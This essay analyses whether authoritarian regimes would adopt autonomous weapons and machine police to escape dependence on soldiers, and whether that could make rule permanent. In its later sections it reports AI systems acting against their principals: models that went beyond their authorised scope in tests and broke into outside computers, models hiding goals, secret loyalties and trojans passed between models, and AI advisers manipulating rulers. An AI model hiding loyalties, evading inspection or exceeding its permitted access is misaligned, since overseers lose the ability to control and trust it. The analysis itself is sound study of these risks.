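# Whether an authoritarian regime would build autonomous military machines to stay in power, and whether they could make its rule permanent

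## The question and the ideas it rests on

Authoritarian rulers depend on soldiers and police to stay in power. When a large crowd demands that a ruler step down and he orders his forces to fire, the outcome depends largely on whether they obey. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, might one day replace these forces. That raises the questions of whether powerful authoritarian governments would use them this way and whether doing so could keep a regime in power for centuries or longer.

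In October 2025, part of Madagascar's army refused to suppress protests over power and water shortages. The protests had begun on 25 September, and by UN figures at least 22 people had died in them, a count that President Andry Rajoelina disputed. On 11 October, soldiers from an elite unit called CAPSAT left their barracks, urged the other security forces to "refuse orders to shoot", clashed with gendarmes and drove into the capital to join the crowd, the German broadcaster DW reported. Rajoelina fled, and on 14 October a CAPSAT colonel announced on national radio that the army had taken power.

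In Iran three months later, the forces obeyed. Protests that merchants in Tehran had started on 28 December 2025 spread to some 200 towns and cities and peaked on 8 January. Amnesty International gathered evidence that Revolutionary Guards, their Basij militia, police and plain-clothes agents took part in the crackdown, which included rifle and shotgun fire from streets and rooftops. The British government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026) cited estimates of 12,000 to 20,000 deaths by mid-January. One human rights agency had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January and was still investigating another 17,091. Observers recorded only one protest between 14 and 28 January. A commentary for Iran International argued that the Islamic Republic was more likely than not to survive without defections from the armed forces. Defection here means that soldiers or police refuse orders to defend the regime.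 Two cases prove little, and Iran's government also cut off the internet and the telephones, while its forces had far more to lose than Madagascar's if the regime fell.

A refusal can also fail to stop a crackdown. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, received orders to send 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into Beijing against the student-led protests. He told his superiors that the protests called for political means, that good and bad people were mixed together in the crowd, and that whoever carried out the order might become a "sinner of history", according to the transcript of his 1990 court-martial in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025). But Xu passed the order on and left his colleagues to decide who would command. NTD's *Rare Video Emerges of Chinese General's Secret Trial for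 Defying Tiananmen Orders* recounts that the army entered the city about two weeks later and opened fire on 3 and 4 June. China's leaders could proceed without one general, but they could hardly have done so if most of the army had refused. A force of machines would remove the chance of refusal at every rank where a machine replaced a person.

Madagascar also illustrates an older problem, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma: an army strong enough to protect a ruler is strong enough to remove him. *Madagascar protests* (Taha, 2025) notes that CAPSAT, the unit that proved strong enough to remove Rajoelina, had played a pivotal part in the 2009 coup that first brought him to power. Officers can seize power themselves in a coup, or they can stand aside while a crowd or a rebel force does it. Rulers try to prevent coups with measures such as setting up rival forces, purging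 officers and promoting by loyalty. This is known as coup-proofing, and it often makes the army less capable. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues from a formal model that the problem is milder than it looks, because officers who overthrow a government must then face its enemies themselves. Machines would still appeal to a nervous ruler because they would be strong without having ambitions, provided that they really did what he told them.

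### The regime and the ruler

An authoritarian regime is a government whose leaders the people cannot remove through free and fair elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), written for the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 6 billion people, 74% of the world's population, live in the autocracies. The report classes India as an autocracy along with China and North Korea, so the label covers governments that differ enormously in how much force they use and how much they would gain from automating it. A totalitarian regime is an authoritarian one that also tries to control all of social and private life. Such regimes are much rarer, and the fear of permanent rule is mostly about them.

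It is easy to confuse a regime with its ruler, and doing so leads to errors in much of the argument about machine forces. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) define a regime by the basic rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group leaders can come from and who has a say in choosing them and in making policy. One regime can therefore have several successive rulers. In their data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, only about 45% of changes of leader brought the regime down, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. More than half of the regimes that broke down were replaced by another autocracy.

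Iran supplies a recent example. American and Israeli strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, and on 8 March a clerical assembly chose his son Mojtaba, who had still not appeared in public by late November, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*. Six men from the national security council, most of them with a background in the Revolutionary Guards, now dominate decisions, by the account in Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader*. The ruler died and the Islamic Republic carried on. (Whether it is quite the same regime by the test that Geddes and her co-authors use is less clear, since power seems to have moved from the cleric's court to the generals.)

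Authoritarian regimes also differ in how far anyone can restrain the leader. Geddes and colleagues distinguish rule by a dominant party, rule by the military as an institution, and personalist rule, in which neither a strong party nor a unified army constrains the dictator. These differences affect who would want machine forces and on what terms. A personal dictator wants to stay alive and in office, and the people best placed to remove him are his own colleagues. An army of machines that answered to him alone would protect him from them. The members of a ruling party would fear such an army, because they want the party to outlive any one leader and may want to be able to remove him. So a party might well buy the machines but refuse to let one man hold the command codes, deliberately keeping some of the regime's old dependence on people.

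### How many people a machine force still needs

In this report, a machine force means armed and policing machines that do the work of soldiers and police with few or no human operators. The number of operators depends on how autonomous the machines are. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) describes a three-part scale from the campaign group Human Rights Watch, which classifies weapons by the human's position relative to the "loop" of observing, deciding and acting.

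At the lowest degree of autonomy, the human is in the loop, operating the machine remotely and choosing each target. An ordinary remotely piloted drone works this way and is not an autonomous weapon. It keeps the operator out of danger, but a government needs about one willing operator for each machine in action at once, and more if operators work in shifts.

At the next degree, the human is on the loop. The machine selects and attacks targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. One supervisor can watch several machines, so fewer people are needed. At the third degree, the human is out of the loop. Once someone activates the weapon, it finds and attacks targets with no one watching. Both count as autonomous weapons because neither needs approval before it strikes. The Turkish outlet Anews explains that whoever activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit,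 or when and where. Autonomous weapons do not strictly require AI, since they can be built to attack whatever their sensors match to a fixed profile, but telling a ringleader from a passer-by is harder.

Some invented ratios illustrate the difference. Suppose a machine replaces each of the 15,000 soldiers Xu Qinxian was to send to Beijing. If the machines were remotely operated, they would still need about 15,000 people. If each person supervised 20 machines, they would need 750. If the machines were fully autonomous, no person would decide whether to fire, but people would still write the software, repair and refuel the machines, supply the ammunition and choose where to send them. None of these people would have to face a crowd, but any of them could sabotage the work or walk away from it.

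The middle degree may matter more politically than its modest technology suggests. A commenter on Heather Roff's essay *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) argued that even riot-control robots under close human supervision would strengthen a ruler's position. The robots could need fewer operators than the police they replaced. The operators could work unarmed in a handful of buildings, with everything they did recorded digitally, and a few armed loyalists could watch many of them. They could still refuse orders, but they could not drive out of the barracks with their weapons and join the protesters, as CAPSAT did. On this reasoning, a regime could depend much less on soldiers well before anyone builds a fully autonomous army. However, the argument is from first principles, and nobody has yet tried the arrangement on a mass uprising.

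International law does little to stop a regime from building such machines. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Anews reports that in November 2026 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN agreement under which talks on these weapons take place, gave their expert group two more years and left open whether its eventual product would be binding. Moreover, the talks are about humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. When a government shoots demonstrators in peacetime, human rights law mostly applies instead.

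### Lasting a long time, and being locked in

Lock-in is a state of affairs in which some feature of the world, such as who rules, is very likely to persist for a very long time. This wording follows Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the paper *AGI and Lock-In*. The research group Formation Research quotes his definition and builds on it, calling a feature locked in if it stays constant, within reasonable margins, from one date to a much later one. The margins are sensible, because a regime could change its leader, slogans and capital and still be recognisably the same regime. But the group also lists the rule of Hitler, Stalin and Mussolini among past lock-ins, and the Nazis held Germany for twelve years, which is a short time under that definition. Finnveden's wording avoids this problem because it concerns how long a feature is likely to last from now on, not how long it has already lasted.

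Lock-in differs from a long dictatorship because it requires the yearly chance of the regime falling to drop nearly to zero and stay there. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 75 years, which is a very long time for a totalitarian regime, but its survival so far doesn't show that its rule is permanent. A regime with a steady 2% chance of falling each year has about an even chance of lasting 34 years and a one in five chance of lasting 80, but only about a one in 600 million chance of lasting a thousand. To produce lock-in, the machines would have to remove almost every way in which regimes end, rather than only help a regime through its next crisis.

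The extreme case is called stable totalitarianism, which the economist Bryan Caplan has examined at length. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice on pressing world problems, describes it as a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or for ever. One path the organisation considers is permanent totalitarian rule in a single large country rather than the whole world, though that regime would still have foreign rivals.

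### Five claims

The full scenario, in which a regime builds machine forces and thereby rules more or less for ever, is a chain of five claims:

1. The regime's leaders want machine forces, and trust them enough to rely on them.
2. The machines can do the work, which includes patrols, searches and arrests as well as shooting.
3. The machines stay obedient to those leaders and to nobody else.
4. The regime can do without its people's labour, so that strikes and sullen, half-hearted work no longer threaten it.
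5. The regime then outlasts its foreign rivals, the deaths of its leaders and its own slow decay.

An argument that needs all five claims to be true is weaker than it seems on reading it through. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five together would have a chance of about 33%. At 50% each, the chance would be about 3%. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and the claims depend on one another. For instance, AI good enough to police a city would probably be good enough to do a lot of the city's work. Lesser conclusions also need fewer of the claims. The first three would be enough to protect a regime from mutiny, which would be a large change even if the regime fell for some other reason forty years later.

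The first claim has some support from military thinkers. Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, hypothesized that authoritarian regimes which see people as weaknesses "will naturally gravitate toward totally automated solutions", in a remark quoted by War on the Rocks. But he had foreign adversaries on the battlefield in mind, and a weapon for fighting another army would not necessarily help a regime control its own capital.

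There are three broad views of this chain of claims. The first is that loyal machines would free a ruler from the supporters he now has to keep content, as Roff argued in 2016. People who hold this view accept the first three claims, at least once the technology matures, and treat the last two as serious possibilities. People who hold the second view accept that rulers will want machine forces and that the machines may work, but deny the third claim. They argue that anyone who can alter the software, or has hidden in it a loyalty to someone else, could turn the machines against the ruler, so he would face the guardianship dilemma again, with programmers and commanders in place of generals. The third view is that no government can rest on force alone. People who hold it can accept that the weapons will be built and will obey, but they deny that weapons can supply the other things a government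 gets from people, such as paperwork, information and the everyday habit of compliance. They therefore reject the fourth claim and much of the second, and so also the fifth.

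## The view that loyal machines would free a ruler from his supporters

The early debate about autonomous weapons was mostly about war. People argued over whether the weapons would kill more or fewer civilians than soldiers do, whether a machine should ever decide to kill, and whether governments would fight more often once they lost fewer soldiers. Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military technology, argued in a 2016 essay for the international politics blog Duck of Minerva that an authoritarian leader has strong reasons to buy such weapons for use against his own people, whether or not he has a foreign enemy.

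Drones were already spreading quickly, and she expected autonomous weapons to follow unless somebody stopped them. Governments that couldn't develop their own would buy them openly or on the black market. She argued that leaders would want these weapons because they would depend less on their supporters. A leader stays in office by keeping a group of supporters content with money, jobs and status. That group has to include the people who carry out violence for him, because he can't risk losing them. Weapons linked to systems that track people's movements, follow what they do online and recognise their faces could find and attack opponents without those people. The leader would then no longer have to worry that they would demand higher pay or turn against a policy. He could also frighten his remaining supporters into obeying instead of rewarding them.

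Roff called the steps hypothetical, and her essay gives little evidence for them beyond the spread of drones. But the step about supporters comes from a theory that political scientists have developed in some detail, which offers a way to assess how much a machine force would be worth to a ruler.

### What supporters cost

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and several co-authors developed selectorate theory from the 1990s onwards, most fully in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has some part, even a nominal one, in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smaller group within it whose support he needs to stay in office. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be millions of party members and the winning coalition a few thousand officials, officers and managers.

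A leader can buy support with public goods, such as roads and clean water, or with private rewards that go only to the coalition. Public goods are the cheaper way to please a large coalition, because private rewards would have to be split among too many people. Private rewards are cheaper when the coalition is small, so the theory predicts corruption and poor public services in that case. Supporters in a small coalition also have a lot to lose if a rival takes over, because he might fill his own coalition with other people. This is more likely when the selectorate is large and the coalition is small. The leader therefore has to pay his supporters only enough to keep them from joining a rival, and he can spend the rest as he likes.

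Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler has a revenue of 100 a year and needs 50 supporters, each of whom wants 1.2 a year to stay loyal. He pays out 60 and keeps 40. If machines that cost 15 a year can do the work of 40 supporters, he pays 12 to the remaining ten and 15 for the machines, and keeps 73. The 40 supporters he dropped used to cost him 48, so the machines are worth buying at any price below 48 a year. The ruler could also gain from the intimidation Roff describes. Even if the machines replaced nobody, they would cover their cost of 15 if fear of them let him cut each supporter's pay from 1.2 to 0.9.

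The weakest assumption here is that the ten remaining supporters would still accept 1.2 each. In selectorate theory, a supporter's price depends on what a rival could offer him. If whoever seized power also gained control of the machines, a rival would need only ten supporters too, and could divide among them the money he would otherwise have divided among fifty. Each supporter could then hold out for close to 6. At that price, the ruler would pay 60 to his supporters and 15 for the machines, and would keep only 25, which is less than he kept before he bought them. Buying the machines leaves him worse off if each supporter's pay rises above 4.5.

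It therefore matters a great deal whether the machines obey whoever holds office or only the current ruler. If they would obey only him, a rival could not promise to inherit them. The rival would still need fifty supporters and would also have to defeat the machines. The ruler's ten remaining supporters would have no better alternative, so he could keep paying them little.

A ruler might buy the machines even on the bad terms, because he also cares how long he stays in office. If he keeps 40 a year and has a 5% chance of losing office each year, he can expect about 20 more years and a total of 800. If the machines leave him with only 25 a year but halve the risk, he can expect about 40 years and a total of 1,000. These totals leave out what may happen to a dictator after he falls, which could include prison or death. So the case for buying depends fairly little on the price of support, provided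 that the machines do make him safer.

### Roff's objections to her own argument

Roff considered the objection that leaders need large bureaucracies, which consist of people, who want something in return for their support. She accepted this. But she replied that every system of oppression so far has relied on human beings to terrorise the population, so that past regimes can't tell us much about one that does not. (Even Hannah Arendt, who denied that any government had ever rested on violence alone, made an exception for robot soldiers.)

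Her reply is right about the past, but it covers only the people who use force. A drone could replace the policeman guarding a tax office, but not the clerks who work there. If the ruler's 50 supporters were 20 security chiefs and 30 administrators, machines could replace at most the 20 chiefs. He would save 24, spend 15 on the machines and keep 49 instead of 40. This gain is much smaller than the gain from 40 to 73, and it would vanish if the machines cost more than 24. To get the full gain, he would need AI that could also do the administrators' work.

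Roff also considered the objection that surveillance and terror rarely work for long because people eventually rise up. She answered that they may or may not. A leader with good technology and an income that doesn't depend on his people, such as foreign aid, might survive, and his success would encourage others. The argument about incentives doesn't need a stronger answer, because a ruler deciding whether to buy the machines will compare the next ten years with them to the next ten years without them. He could reasonably buy them even if they would fail to keep his grandson in power.

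### Replacing only some of the police

The ruler also needn't wait for machines that can do everything. The commenter who suggested riot-control robots with a small, closely watched staff of operators gave two further reasons why partial automation would help. The first is that an operator in a distant building is in no danger, so the regime can recruit people who would never risk their lives for it.

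The commenter's other reason is that robots could put down a protest without creating martyrs. A single death can do a regime more harm than many arrests. Iranians protested for months in 2022 after Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police. A policeman facing a crowd may shoot because he is afraid. Since a robot has no life to protect, its operator can let it take blows and use less lethal weapons. This would help a government that wants to disperse crowds quietly more than one that is prepared to kill thousands. The argument also depends on protesters being less outraged when a robot harms someone than when a policeman does, and they might be more outraged.

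With partial automation, a regime would not have to replace all its supporters at once. In the invented example, a machine that replaced just five supporters would be worth buying at any price below 6. A regime could make one purchase at a time, justifying each by its own savings, without ever having to decide to build an army that could do without people. A country that imports finished machines could do this in quite small steps. The process would be less gradual for a country that develops its own weapons, because it has to pay for the research before it replaces anyone.

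The commenter called the loyal forces that a regime needs to survive the "selectorate", but in selectorate theory they belong to the winning coalition. The distinction matters because, under the theory, robots that shrink the coalition but not the selectorate make each remaining supporter easier to replace, and so more careful to keep the ruler's favor.

### Machines loyal to one person

Roff assumed that the weapons would obey the leader. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how AI could come to be loyal to one person. They assume technology much more capable than today's, with AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. They argue that with such technology, a leader would no longer have to earn loyalty and keep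 earning it, because his staff could consist of systems trained to be loyal to him.

They don't expect this to happen by default, at least in a democracy, because many people will want military AI to follow the law. But they describe how it might happen anyway. In their scenario, military officials buy robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. In the rush, the developers train the system to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots sometimes carry out his illegal orders, including ones that would help him seize power.

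Better drafting would not entirely solve the problem. A head of state has legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis the courts, the legislature and the president may disagree about what is legal. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems will usually have less information about their situation than people do and will be easier to fool. A soldier in the street can see whether the crowd is armed and hear what it is demanding. A commander might tell a machine that the people in front of it are foreign saboteurs.

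Such a workforce could also become much cheaper. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price, and that large-scale production could bring this below $1. A year has 8,760 hours and the average American works about 1,800 of them, so at that lower rate a robot that ran nonstop would work as many hours as nearly five people for less than $9,000 a year. A robot built to withstand a riot would cost more than one that stacks shelves, and it would spend some of those hours charging or under repair. Still, at anything near that price, the ruler in the example would easily stay below his limit of 48.

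The report is mainly about coups, but its scenarios show that a ruler already in office is in a very different position from someone plotting to replace him. The ruler can ask for obedient machines openly. He appoints the people who write the specifications, can justify the machines as national defence, and can misuse the procurement system to equip a personal guard. A plotter outside the chain of command must work in secret, because he fails if anyone finds out too early. He could make the machines secretly loyal to himself during development, hack into many of them at once, or build a force of his own that nobody notices until he uses it.

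The plotter's one advantage is that he needs control only briefly. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A ruler who depends on machines starts from a stronger position, but he has to keep control of them every day of his rule, through every software update and change of staff.

An authoritarian ruler would have an easier time than the president in the scenario, because no independent court or parliament could block him. Any resistance would have to come from his own colleagues. To prevent coups in democracies, Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person command enough military AI to seize power, that large operations require approval from several senior people, and that the machines come from more than one supplier. A ruling party afraid of its own leader could adopt all three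 rules. It would be unlikely to adopt their more tentative suggestion that fully autonomous weapons never fire on a country's own citizens.

If no one restrained the ruler, he could then replace the allies who had helped him. Davidson and colleagues think this could concentrate power more than anything in history has, because a leader who began with human supporters could end with none. In the example, the coalition would shrink from ten to zero, so he would have nobody to pay and nobody could threaten to leave.

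### Orders that people refuse

Even a well-paid soldier may refuse to shoot into a crowd. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, emphasised this limit on rulers in January 2026. His essay "The Adolescence of Technology" warns about the dangers of very powerful AI, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed "Empowering authoritarians" among the essay's specific warnings, along with huge job losses.

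Amodei argues, in a passage Magee quotes on The Health Care Blog, that autocracies today can be only so repressive because they need people to carry out their orders. He imagines "millions or billions of fully automated armed drones" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026), each controlled by powerful AI and all coordinated by a still more powerful AI. The Decoder reports his worry that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In March, according to Business Today (2026), he warned that a very small group, or even a single leader, could control 10 million autonomous drones, and said that human soldiers can question unlawful commands.

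At the earlier ratio of one supervisor for every 20 machines, 10 million drones would need 500,000 supervisors. One leader could command such a force alone only if software did nearly all the supervising. So the danger that Amodei describes depends more on AI that can plan and run a huge operation by itself than on the drones, which already exist in simpler forms.

In the arithmetic of supporters, machines only make a ruler's existing methods cheaper. Amodei's concern adds that, if soldiers have moral limits, machines would also let a ruler do things that no amount of pay could get done, such as continuing to kill after the army is no longer willing to. That would matter most in the kind of crisis that brings regimes down. How much it would matter depends on how often soldiers actually refuse. Amodei says only, in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that trained professionals are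 "more likely to object" to unlawful orders than a drone army would be, and he offers this as a reason for policy, not as a finding.

His main remedy in that essay is to make autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, accountable to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. This could restrain a president whose courts are independent, but where the ruler appoints the judges and controls the legislature, machines that complied with all three would still be obeying him.

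### Costly weapons and cheap ones

The fear that a new weapon could make tyranny permanent is older than the computer industry. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, an article for the weekly *Tribune* in October 1945, George Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He thought the American and French revolutions were possible because the musket worked fairly well and people could make it almost anywhere.

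The atomic bomb required an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage. Orwell therefore expected two or three super-states that could not conquer one another and whose subjects had lost all power to revolt. He thought the result might be an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity".

One of the states Orwell had in mind, the Soviet Union, broke up in 1991 while it still had thousands of nuclear warheads. The warheads were useless against crowds in its own cities. Tanks might have been useful, but their crews could refuse orders. Orwell compared the state's weapons with the people's and left out the men who operate the state's weapons. A machine force would replace most of those men, so his prediction may be more accurate for armed robots than it was for the atomic bomb.

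It isn't clear, however, whether drones would favour rebels or governments under Orwell's rule. A small drone with a grenade attached is cheap, easy to smuggle and simple enough for rebels to build, much like the rifle. The advanced AI that might coordinate millions of them is more like the battleship, because it needs enormous data centres and chips that very few companies can make. Orwell also said that a simple weapon helps the weak only while there is no defence against it. If a government's expensive system could reliably shoot down or jam the rebels' cheap drones, the government would have the advantage.

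Eric Drexler extended the worry from soldiers to everyone else in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that could build things molecule by molecule and copy themselves. He argued that states have needed people as workers because human labour has been the foundation of state power. With self-copying machines and advanced AI, a state would no longer need them, and he feared that a totalitarian one might simply kill them. Roff's leader stops paying his police but still has a population to rule, whereas Drexler's state would have no practical reason to keep its population. Drexler's scenario depends on technology far beyond armed drones.

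### The fear of falling behind

A regime might also build machine forces simply because its rivals were building them, with no thought of repression. Roff listed status and deterrence, as well as oppression, among the reasons governments would want autonomous weapons. Davidson and colleagues expect competition to push armed forces towards automation, especially in the United States and China. Each side's efforts to protect itself look threatening to the other, so both keep upgrading. AI could make this worse by speeding up military research, because a country that fell a year behind might then be a whole generation of weapons behind.

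In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the political scientist Michael Horowitz asked who would buy autonomous weapons. CNAS's *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), which introduces the article, names the jihadist group ISIS, democracies and autocracies as candidates. It warns that looking only at rich democracies such as the United States may hide important trends. All three candidates might want the weapons to fight enemies. An autocracy has a further reason if its leaders distrust their own army, because every machine they buy reduces the number of soldiers they have to trust.

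Military competition with other countries makes machine forces more likely, because even a government confident of its people's support would want to keep up. This motive is also easier to admit to. A ruler who told his generals that he wanted robots so that he could depend on them less would alarm them, but they might well agree if he asked for the same robots to keep up with the Americans. The machines would then be available for use at home, whatever the original reason for buying them. Robots can be used for purposes their designers did not intend. In July 2016, police in Dallas improvised a weapon by fitting an explosive to a remotely piloted bomb-disposal robot. Battlefield weapons would still need adapting before they could patrol a city or make arrests.

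In many authoritarian governments, fear of foreign enemies is hard to separate from fear of the people. Rulers often blame protests on foreign agents, and some foreigners do recommend interference. The Decoder reports that Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and to use better AI to win the information war. A ruler who took this seriously would see controlling his own streets as part of national defence.

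But winning wars and preventing coups require different machines. In a war the enemy jams radio links, so a weapon must be able to act on its own or take orders from a nearby commander. A ruler worried about a coup wants every machine to wait for his personal order and to stop when he tells it to. If he built his force to win wars, he would have to leave much of the control to field commanders and software, and he would then depend on the loyalty of those commanders and the people who wrote the software.

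## The view that machines would bring the ruler new dangers

A ruler with a machine force would have to trust the people who write its software and those who repair, operate and supply the machines. Sceptics of machine forces can agree that soldiers are dangerous to dictators, but they think a careful dictator would keep most of his soldiers, because rulers have had centuries of practice managing generals and none managing the people who control an army of machines.

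### The people behind the machines

The guardianship dilemma applies to engineers much as it does to generals. An engineer skilled enough to make the machines obey the ruler could also make them obey somebody else. A ruler can roughly judge a general's loyalty by his friends, his debts and how he behaved in the last crisis. But very few rulers could read a drone's software, and even they wouldn't have time to read all of it.

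The ruler would also still need the engineers after they had delivered the machines. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) revisits the objections of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel advising the "Star Wars" missile defence programme of the 1980s. Parnas observed that military software becomes reliable only through repairs in the field. Helicopters carried programmers to Navy ships, and the trucks that held computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A machine force would need similar attention for as long as the ruler relied on it, and each repair would give engineers a chance to change what the machines do.

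The best reply is that engineers are easier to control than generals, because they don't command thousands of armed men who know them. A regime can watch a few hundred engineers closely, pay them very well and arrange the work so that nobody can change the software alone. The Soviet Union kept its nuclear weapons designers in closed cities, and they never used their bombs against the government. But bomb designers lose control of a weapon when they hand it over, whereas the people who issue software updates keep some control over every machine.

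The ruler would have fewer people to watch, but each would have more bargaining power. An officer who can bring one battalion over to a rival is worth roughly that battalion's pay. If ten engineers could each disable the whole force, each could ask for much more. The ruler could weaken them by requiring several of them to approve any change, but he would then need reviewers as skilled as the engineers, and would have to trust those reviewers.

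### Secret loyalties

An engineer's betrayal could also stay hidden for years. Davidson and colleagues' account of AI loyal to one leader supports the opposite view, but they also describe secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions built into AI systems to serve someone other than their apparent master. They compare such a system to a human spy. A secretly loyal robot would pass its tests and guard the palace properly until its real master told it to help with a coup.

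Davidson and colleagues distinguish a secretly loyal system from a trojan, a hidden change that makes a system misbehave only in response to a few inputs chosen in advance. A secretly loyal system could work out how to help its real master in situations he had not foreseen. But a plotter might need only a trojan. If every machine froze on receiving a certain signal, the ruler would have no guards, and a small human force could overthrow him. Davidson and colleagues cite a history of coups, according to which 60 soldiers were enough in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten in Ghana in 1981.

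By April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues wrote, researchers had already built demonstration models that hid their goals until they could act on them. Davidson and colleagues thought that this deception was still crude and easy to discover, and that secretly planting it in a prominent AI system would be very difficult because it took so much technical work. They expect both obstacles to shrink. Once AI systems can do AI research, the head of a laboratory could have them plant a secret loyalty without involving any employees. Those systems could then build the same loyalty into the models they help to design, and those models could pass it on to later ones, until one of them runs a weapon. An army that carefully inspected its robots on delivery might therefore miss a loyalty that was planted several years earlier.

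Inspectors can test a model on huge numbers of inputs, study the patterns of activity inside it and search its training data for signs of tampering. A dictator is better placed than most customers to demand all the data, since he can imprison anyone who withholds it. But he still needs inspectors who are as capable as the builders and have AI tools about as good as theirs. If only one laboratory in the country has that ability, it will in effect be inspecting its own work.

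### Losing the whole force at once

Machines that run the same software could all turn against a ruler within a minute, whereas human soldiers usually defect one unit at a time. In Madagascar, other units had three days after CAPSAT's mutiny to decide what to do. A ruler who has lost one regiment may have time to pay the next one more, bring in loyal troops or flee the country.

If a ruler has 100 human battalions, and each independently has a 5% chance of turning against him in a crisis, he will lose five on average and almost certainly fewer than 20. If he instead has 100 machine battalions that run the same software, and there is a 5% chance that the software contains a hidden flaw, he will still lose five on average, but with a 95% chance of losing none and a 5% chance of losing all 100. Real soldiers are less independent than this example assumes, because they watch what other units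 do, and a few refusals can persuade the rest that the ruler is finished. But that takes hours or days, and some units may stay loyal.

Machines can share a flaw by accident. Davidson and colleagues point out that if AI from a single laboratory designs most of a country's weapons in a hurry, it may reuse the same software throughout. A hacker who found a few weaknesses could then seize or disable most of the force.

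The ruler could reduce this danger by buying from several suppliers and having their machines guard against one another. With three equal forces, each with its own 5% chance of a hidden flaw, the chance that two or more are flawed is only about 0.7%. However, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to about 14%, and a third of the army may be enough to kill him. The 0.7% figure also holds only if the suppliers share nothing that could give them all the same flaw. If all three used the same AI model to write their software, and there was a 2% chance that it had planted a flaw in all of them, the chance of losing most of the force would be about 2.7%. That is still lower than the 5% with a single supplier, but the shared model cancels nearly half of the reduction.

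So buying from several suppliers protects the ruler well against losing everything, but does little to stop a quick attack on the palace. It resembles the old practice of setting up rival armies and has some of the same drawbacks, since forces that must be able to fight each other will find it harder to fight together. It also suits large countries better, because a small dictatorship that imports its machines may not find three suppliers willing to sell to it, and any foreign supplier may answer to a government with plans of its own.

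### Machines that do not do as they are told

A machine force could also fail the ruler even if nobody had tampered with it. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025), a legal theorist in Hong Kong, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, although they seem well placed to control it. He uses "a-legality" for behaviour that the law can't sensibly call either legal or illegal. He thinks autonomous AI is moving into this category because legal orders work by threatening people, and nobody can threaten software. A regime can jail a disloyal officer or frighten him into confessing, but an AI agent has no body to jail and can copy itself or move to a computer abroad. Appeals to honour and sacrifice fail for the same reason, so "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in the human sense.

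This shows less than Veitch suggests. A ruler threatens an officer because he can't directly change what the officer wants. He can retrain a machine, test copies of it in a thousand staged coups, or delete it. If the training works, he doesn't need to punish the machine, and it will protect him just as well without feeling anything for him. Veitch's doubt that the training will work is more convincing, though he mostly just asserts that AI will develop in ways no regime can predict or align with its values. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had gone beyond their authorised scope during tests and broken into other organisations' computers. A dictator's engineers would face the same problem and would probably be less free to report it.

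The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a related argument in his book *Nexus* and in interviews about it. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he points out that no democratic revolution ever overthrew a Roman emperor, but subordinates killed, deposed or manipulated dozens of them. He argues that a dictator who adopts advanced AI gains a subordinate more powerful than himself that he cannot control, and so "should be terrified by AI". In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says that an AI that had learned to manipulate the US president might still face Congress, the courts, the state governors and the press, whereas in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to the book, quotes his conclusion that dictators are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield".

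Harari describes an adviser more than an army. His AI gains power by choosing what the ruler sees and whom he suspects, but dictators already get plenty of bad information from frightened subordinates. He also assumes that the AI can't be controlled, which is most of what he needs to prove. But the adviser is dangerous even if it has no aims of its own, because a human plotter could use it. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI system for advice. A few plotters hack it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over, so nobody resists.

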